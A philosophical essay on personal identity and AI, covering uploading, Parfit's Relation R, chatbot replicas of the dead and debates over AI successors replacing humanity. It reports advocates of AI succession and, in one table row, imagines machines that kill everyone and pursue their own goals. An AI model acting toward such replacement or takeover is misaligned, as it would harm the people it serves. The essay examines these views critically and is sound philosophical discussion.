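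The remaining option is to stop promising survival and instead recommend machines because they would preserve Relation R. Weir raises two objections. The first is that people who value Relation R should prefer modest enhancements, since radical ones weaken it. The table supports this objection. He also thinks few people will care about successors who are not "in any deeper sense us". He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles.

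That second objection leaves out how Parfit's view affects ordinary survival. If reductionism is true, Weir has no deeper connection to the man who will finish his next article either, so it would be inconsistent for him to care about that man but dismiss a close copy merely because it isn't him. Despite Weir's dilemma, then, a transhumanist can say that uploading is about as good as living until tomorrow, whatever that is worth. But she can't keep describing death as the enormous tragedy that uploading prevents. Parfit thinks that his own death means only that no later experiences will be connected to his present ones in certain ways, and that when he describes it like this, his death seems to disappear.

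### Property, promises and punishment

Even if the machine isn't Ruth, it might still be right to give it some of her rights and duties. Locke, Butler and Reid connected personal identity with responsibility and desert, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *First, Second, and Other Selves* points out. Parfit agrees that several moral principles presuppose claims about identity. But he thinks that when the law requires an answer in a difficult case, lawmakers can decide on one rather than having to discover it. They might decide that a person continues to exist if surgeons replace less than half her body, just as they might decide that a stereo is the same one if its new parts cost less than half its original price.

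Property is the easiest of the three. People often leave their houses to others, so if the law allowed machines to own things, Ruth could leave hers to the machine without anyone having to decide whether it was her. Two copies could divide the money, even though they couldn't divide her identity. The law would still need to specify whether her estate passed at the scan, because that would affect her life insurer and her other heirs.

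Whether the machine should keep Ruth's promises depends more on what she promised. If she borrowed a neighbour's car and the machine now has it, the machine should give it back, as any heir should. If she promised to keep a friend's secret, the machine should keep it too, because it knows the secret only through her. A promise to be faithful to her husband is different, because he accepted it from Ruth and may not want a marriage with a machine, let alone with two. It seems best to let him decide whether to hold the machine to that promise, and to let the machine refuse.

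Punishment is harder because an heir can't settle it like a debt. Suppose Ruth commits a robbery and then has herself copied. If only the robber can deserve punishment, and the copy is someone else, the copy is innocent, but if Relation R is enough for someone to deserve punishment, the copy is guilty. Two copies would then both be guilty, and a ten-year sentence for each would mean twenty years in prison for one robbery. Dividing the sentence between them would be no better, since a robber could shorten each copy's term by making more copies.

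*The practical importance of personal identity* bases responsibility on direct control, which we exercise through the will. Ordinarily, our decisions directly control only our own actions. But if Ruth decides before the scan to hide the money, and the copy wakes up and hides it, she seems to have controlled the copy much as she controls her own later actions. This could make her responsible for what the copy does. Whether the copy is responsible for Ruth's robbery is a separate question, since the copy had no control over it.

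The threat of sending Ruth's copy to prison will deter her if she cares about it as much as she cares about her own future, whether or not the copy would be her. But an effective threat can still be unjust. People also care about their children, and we don't imprison children for what their parents did. Anyone who defends punishing the copy has to explain why it is more like the robber than like the robber's child. They can point out that it inherits her plans and her willingness to rob. That argument is weaker if the engineers have removed the willingness. An altered copy that was horrified by the robbery might deserve little or no punishment, though it should still return the money.

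## Machines made without scanning a brain

Engineers could also make a machine to replace Ruth without starting from her brain. They could build a likeness of her from her letters, photographs and medical records, or build an artificial mind that takes over her work without imitating anyone. Some people say that machines of the second kind would be humanity's children, or that we would live on in them, but it isn't obvious whether these people mean that anyone would literally survive.

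### Rebuilding Einstein

Chalmers discusses reconstruction from records, such as letters, recordings and genetic material, as a last resort for people whose brains were not preserved. He thinks a superintelligent AI could work out a good deal from even these records, because there are limits on how a human mind can be put together. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might produce something close to a functional isomorph of the original person.

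Suppose an AI builds a machine from records of Albert Einstein. Chalmers says that on the optimistic view, this would be like Einstein waking from a long coma, while on the pessimistic view, the machine would be at best a copy of him. If the records are brain scans, the process is ordinary copying with a delay, and Chalmers thinks much the same views are available when the AI uses other records. A closest-continuer theorist, for example, might accept the machine as Einstein because he has no living body to compete with it.

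A brain scan, however, can capture events that a box of letters doesn't record. Suppose that Ruth stole a plum from a neighbour's tree when she was seven and never told anyone. A good enough scan would copy the trace that the theft left in her brain. But her letters and films might have been exactly the same if she had left the plum alone. In that case, an AI working from them would have built the same machine either way, so nothing the machine seems to remember about plums depends on what she did. If the AI gives it a memory of the theft because many children steal fruit, the memory is accurate only by luck.

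If Ruth had always changed the subject when anyone mentioned plums, and the AI inferred the theft from that, there would be a causal route from the theft to the machine. That is enough on the widest reading of the psychological criterion. The wide reading also requires the route to be reliable, and inferring a stolen plum from a change of subject is not. So for a psychological theorist, the question is how much of Ruth's mind her records determine. Most people who have ever lived left records that determine almost nothing about their minds. Even with a larger archive, such as Einstein's, two museums could each build a machine from the same records, much as Olson's two societies each wanted a Wittgenstein. The two Einsteins might remember different childhoods because each museum's AI had filled the gaps with its own guesses.

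According to an AI-generated summary of a colloquium in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025), the physicist Frank Tipler predicted that machines at the end of time will have infinite computing power and will resurrect everyone who ever lived as a simulation. These machines could run every possible human mind, so they would need no records of the people they resurrected. One of those minds would match Ruth perfectly, including the plum. But the machines would have run the same mind even if she had never lived, so it would not be her on any causal version of the psychological criterion.

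Moravec suggests collecting better records during life. Ruth would wear a computer, perhaps as a pair of glasses. Its program would start with her genetic makeup and a general model of the human mind, then record her for years, until it could predict everything she did and fool her friends on the phone. When she died, the program would be installed in a mechanical body and take over her responsibilities. This would capture far more about her than letters do, but the program is already running while Ruth is alive, and nobody would say then that it is Ruth. Her death doesn't change the program, so it is hard to see how dying could turn it into her.

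### Chatbots of the dead

The likenesses companies sell today are much cruder. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes how the chatbot company Replika began. After Eugenia Kuyda's best friend died in a traffic accident, she fed their saved online conversations into an AI system, which produced a chatbot version of the friend. Other companies now offer similar services.

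Strasser also worked on a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The researchers made it by further training GPT-3, a language model much weaker than today's, on his writings. When they put philosophical questions to both Dennett and the chatbot, experts had difficulty telling the answers apart, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance. Dennett agreed to the project on the understanding that the chatbot would not outlive him, and the researchers deleted it after his death. He evidently didn't regard it as a way of surviving. Even if a person is an organization of information, as he believed, a program that predicts his next word needn't have the right organization.

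A search history can also reveal a lot about a person. For a project called "Made to measure", a group of Berlin artists obtained five years of an anonymous woman's Google searches, pieced together her life from them, and filmed an actress re-enacting it. When they found the woman and showed her the film, she said it was often strikingly accurate, even about how she had felt. She eventually ended the meeting because she could no longer separate her own memories from the performance. Yet the actress knew the woman's life only as a biographer would, and nobody would have said that she had become the same person, however accurate her performance was.

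A chatbot made from someone's messages is in much the same position as the actress. Consider the direct links that Parfit thought connect a person to her later self:

- *Memory.* The messages describe some of the friend's experiences, but only as he or she chose to tell them to Kuyda. The chatbot has the description and not the trace, like the hypnotist's patient who "remembered" Ruth's wedding.
- *Intention.* If the friend was planning to learn Italian, the chatbot can talk about the plan. It won't start going to classes.
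- *Belief.* A language model can produce what someone with a certain belief would write. With different instructions, it can produce what an opponent would write just as easily, which suggests that it doesn't hold the belief.

The strongest argument that the chatbot is the same person as the friend is similarity of character, because the chatbot may keep the friend's jokes and turns of phrase. Better models will imitate people more convincingly, but they will still have no access to what those people never recorded.

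### Slivers of a person

Karpus and Strasser accept that present replicas are not the people they imitate, but they argue that a replica might *extend* someone without being that person. They start from Parfit's claim that psychological connectedness comes in degrees. They use "personhood" to mean the beliefs, desires, memories and dispositions that make someone who she is. A "sliver" of her personhood is a small part of this that carries over to another being, but not enough for the person to continue.

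Karpus and Strasser then distinguish replicas by whether they are conscious. A conscious replica with all of Ruth's psychology would extend her almost completely. A "zombie" replica has no experiences, though Ruth's beliefs and tastes determine what it does. If psychological links require both beings to be conscious, the zombie replica doesn't extend her at all. If they don't, it may extend her at least slightly. Karpus and Strasser leave this question open. They mention Patrick Stokes's view that someone could continue in such a replica as a *person* but not as a *self*, because only a self can look forward to experiences and later remember them.

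A zombie replica could pass on Ruth's beliefs even if it carries nothing of her itself. Her grandson might talk to it and come to share her belief that eating meat is wrong. Karpus and Strasser say that Ruth extends into him only if he sincerely adopts the belief and gets it from her. It would not count if she merely provoked him into disagreeing, or if he had reached the same conclusion independently. A book can also pass on beliefs this way, but Ruth chooses the words in her book, while a chatbot generates its own and so does part of the interpreting. The grandson might end up with a belief that Ruth never held, which is why Karpus and Strasser think a replica should disclose how weak its connection to the original is.

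They ask whether this is absurd, since it seems to imply that parts of Jesus and Muhammad still exist in their followers. One could avoid this implication by holding that a person must be conscious or must form beliefs independently. Or one could accept that parts of them still exist but deny that such a small part is a person.

Accepting it does little harm but offers Ruth very little. Suppose that a thousand readers each adopt a different one of her thousand most important beliefs. All the beliefs have been passed on, but nobody is Ruth, because no single reader has enough of them. Moravec expects something similar to happen to uploaded people, who will trade memories and skills until each of them remembers mostly other people's experiences and "larger, communal egos" replace individuals. He presents this as progress. Anyone who cares about Relation R has to ask how much of it would connect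 the original person to any one of those egos.

### Humanity's children

When a machine isn't modelled on anyone, people usually compare it to a child. Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and he and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky both suggested that replacing us with artificial minds could be a good thing. At the Terasem colloquium, Stefano Vaj argued that if AIs are our mind children, their spread through space could count as continuing the human legacy. He also remarked that every generation gives way to the next.

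Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose artificial successors only in case humanity faces extinction. They imagine a slowly developing threat, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They think that conscious, rational life has value in itself, and that if none exists elsewhere, human extinction could remove most or all of the value in the universe. They therefore argue that people facing such a threat should prepare humanoid robots to take over.

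Some of these robots would be successors to particular people, with each receiving a person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, along with character traits inferred from that person's history. Others would be successors to no one in particular, with knowledge of the world, some typical human experiences, and an average psychology with selected improvements. All the robots would share certain traits, such as rationality and an aversion to harming others. Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine-learning algorithm choose these traits and the people to replicate, since they doubt that humans could agree in time.

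The traits the robots share weaken the claim that any one of them continues a particular person. Ruth was impatient. If her robot is as gentle as all the others because the same algorithm made them gentle, its gentleness does not connect it to her.

Lavazza and Vilaça admit that the robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are. They claim only that the robots would preserve part of what is valuable about humans, because they could extend our knowledge and treat each other well. The robots might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards something like us.

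Erler's reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, notes that psychological continuity doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness. If a state counts as a belief or memory just because of what it does, an unconscious robot could have such states and be continuous with Ruth. On the psychological criterion, she could then survive human extinction as a machine that felt nothing. Erler doubts both the assumptions behind this and that such a life would be worth having. Few people would choose extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read.

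This is a strong objection to unconscious successors. Lavazza and Vilaça could answer that a library has some value even with no one in it, but that seems to be because someone may come in and read the books. The value of their robots may therefore depend mostly on the plan to restart life. Erler thinks the outcome would be much better if the successors were conscious. If they were also continuous with particular humans, Erler would call the result a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but its members survive.

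### Advocates and critics of succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn from rewards, thinks succession will happen whether or not we plan it. He gave his argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
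3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will succeed us.

Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the successors would continue us, because conquerors also gain resources and power. Sutton says we can choose to call the machines our offspring and be proud of them, or to say they are not us and be horrified, and he chooses pride. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he said AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe.

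Sutton may be right that this is partly a choice. Adoptive parents make a child part of their family by deciding to, and perhaps we could do the same for machines. But deciding to be proud of a machine wouldn't make Ruth any more likely to wake up in it, because numerical identity isn't up to us in that way.

Patel objects that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be like them. He thinks we should try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to give, but agrees that any change should be voluntary.

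Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, hosts a podcast on how to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. In one episode, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he interviewed the cosmologist Martin Rees, who regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to oppose such views. At a symposium Faggella organized in New York, former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. According to Vox, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with that.

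Other critics doubt that we would get the successor we hoped for. A reader of the online essay *The memetics of AI successionism* sums up one of its arguments as "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get." A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, another essay against the idea, imagines a forest whose wolves and bears never attack people. The commenter would be delighted if such a forest existed somewhere, but wouldn't want it to replace every forest on earth, because variety also has value. Similarly, one could welcome machines that were better than us in many ways without wanting them to replace us.

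At the Terasem colloquium, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared letting AI explore space for us to using a forklift at the gym. A forklift makes sense if the aim is to move the weights, but not if the aim is to get stronger. If exploring is valuable partly because it develops courage and perseverance in the explorers, machines can't get that value for us.

### One part in a million

The comparison with children has some basis, because a model trained on human writing depends causally on millions of people. Suppose a novelist called Ida wrote a hundred novels of 100,000 words each, and developers trained a model on 10 trillion words, including all 10 million of hers. Her novels would make up one millionth of the training text. If the finished model were a conscious person, would it be Ida?

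The machine has neither Ida's body nor her brain, so it isn't Ida on any physical theory of personal identity. Someone who believes in souls has no reason to expect it to have Ida's soul rather than another writer's or a new one.

On the psychological criterion, the model has far too few links to Ida to be the same person. If we divided 1,000 direct links among the writers by word count, Ida would get a thousandth of one link, and strong connectedness requires 500. This is only an illustration, since one sentence that everyone quotes may influence the model more than ten forgotten novels. Ida's influence on the model is also the wrong kind. The model learned to predict the words of people who disagreed with each other, so it can argue for or against her pacifism, which doesn't count as adopting her belief by Karpus and Strasser's test.

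A closest-continuer theorist might consider the model a candidate for being Ida if nothing else was left of her. But the theory also requires the link to be close enough, and a chatbot trained only on her novels would be closer to her than the model is.

If supplying a millionth of the text were enough to make a writer the same person as the model, Ida would be the model, and so would Omar, who also wrote 10 million of the words. Ida and Omar would then be the same person, which contradicts the fact that they are two different novelists. This is Williams's argument about Guy Fawkes in reverse, with two earlier people and one later one. The non-branching clause excludes rival successors. A psychological theorist could add a clause that excludes rival predecessors, but then no model trained on many people's writing would be any of them.

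Someone who believes in slivers can still say that the model contains one of Ida's. Her daughter probably has a larger one.

### Persistence, lineage and inheritance

The claim that machines would continue *us* is more plausible if "us" means humanity rather than each individual. But the claim can then mean that a lineage or culture continues, or that later beings inherit our values, and neither is the same as a person persisting.

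A person persists only if someone later is numerically identical to her, but a lineage or culture can continue without any individual lasting, as long as its later members come from the earlier ones in the right way. Families continue through birth and adoption, and sciences through teaching. Hume's republic can likewise continue after all its citizens have been replaced. Machines that learned from human writing and worked alongside human scientists would have a reasonable claim to belong to our culture, though not to our species.

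Later beings inherit the values of earlier ones if they care about the same things, and do so because of the earlier beings. To find out whether machines had inherited our values, we would have to look at how they behaved when behaving well put them at a disadvantage, and at how they came to behave that way.

Each of these can occur without the others:

| Case | Does Ruth persist? | Does her lineage or culture continue? | Do her values pass on? |
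|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is the last human alive and gives up her ideals | Yes | Only until she dies | No |
| Ruth dies and her children reject everything she stood for | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth dies and aliens adopt the ideals in her only surviving book | No | Barely | Yes |
| Machines trained on human writing kill everyone and pursue goals of their own | No | Perhaps | No |

Having descendants or people who inherit her values can't make Ruth persist, because she can have both while she is alive. Her daughter may share all her ideals, but the daughter doesn't become Ruth when Ruth dies.

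Still, Ruth can reasonably care more about her heirs than about her own survival. Suppose she could either live for five more years, after which there would never be another conscious being anywhere, or die tonight and leave a world of kind, conscious machines that would go on doing science and playing music for a million years. Many people would choose to die tonight, and they could do so without believing that they would survive as the machines. Ruth wants someone to cure diseases and wants cruelty to end, and both would be good whether or not she was there to see them. If humans were certain to die out, conscious successors who cared about what we cared about would be far better than nothing.

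Parfit gives her a further reason. He wrote that when he believed in a deeper fact about identity, his life seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he stopped believing in it, the walls disappeared and other people were "closer." If he is right, the difference between Ruth's own future and her heirs' future is a matter of the number and kind of links. An independent successor would have very few links to her, so she would still lose nearly all of what Relation R preserves, but she would have less reason to think that everything important ended with her.

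This is a good argument for wanting successors if humans are dying out, and perhaps for making some to live alongside us, but not for replacing people who would otherwise live. Parents hope that their children will outlive them and carry on what they cared about, but that gives the children no reason to hasten their parents' deaths.
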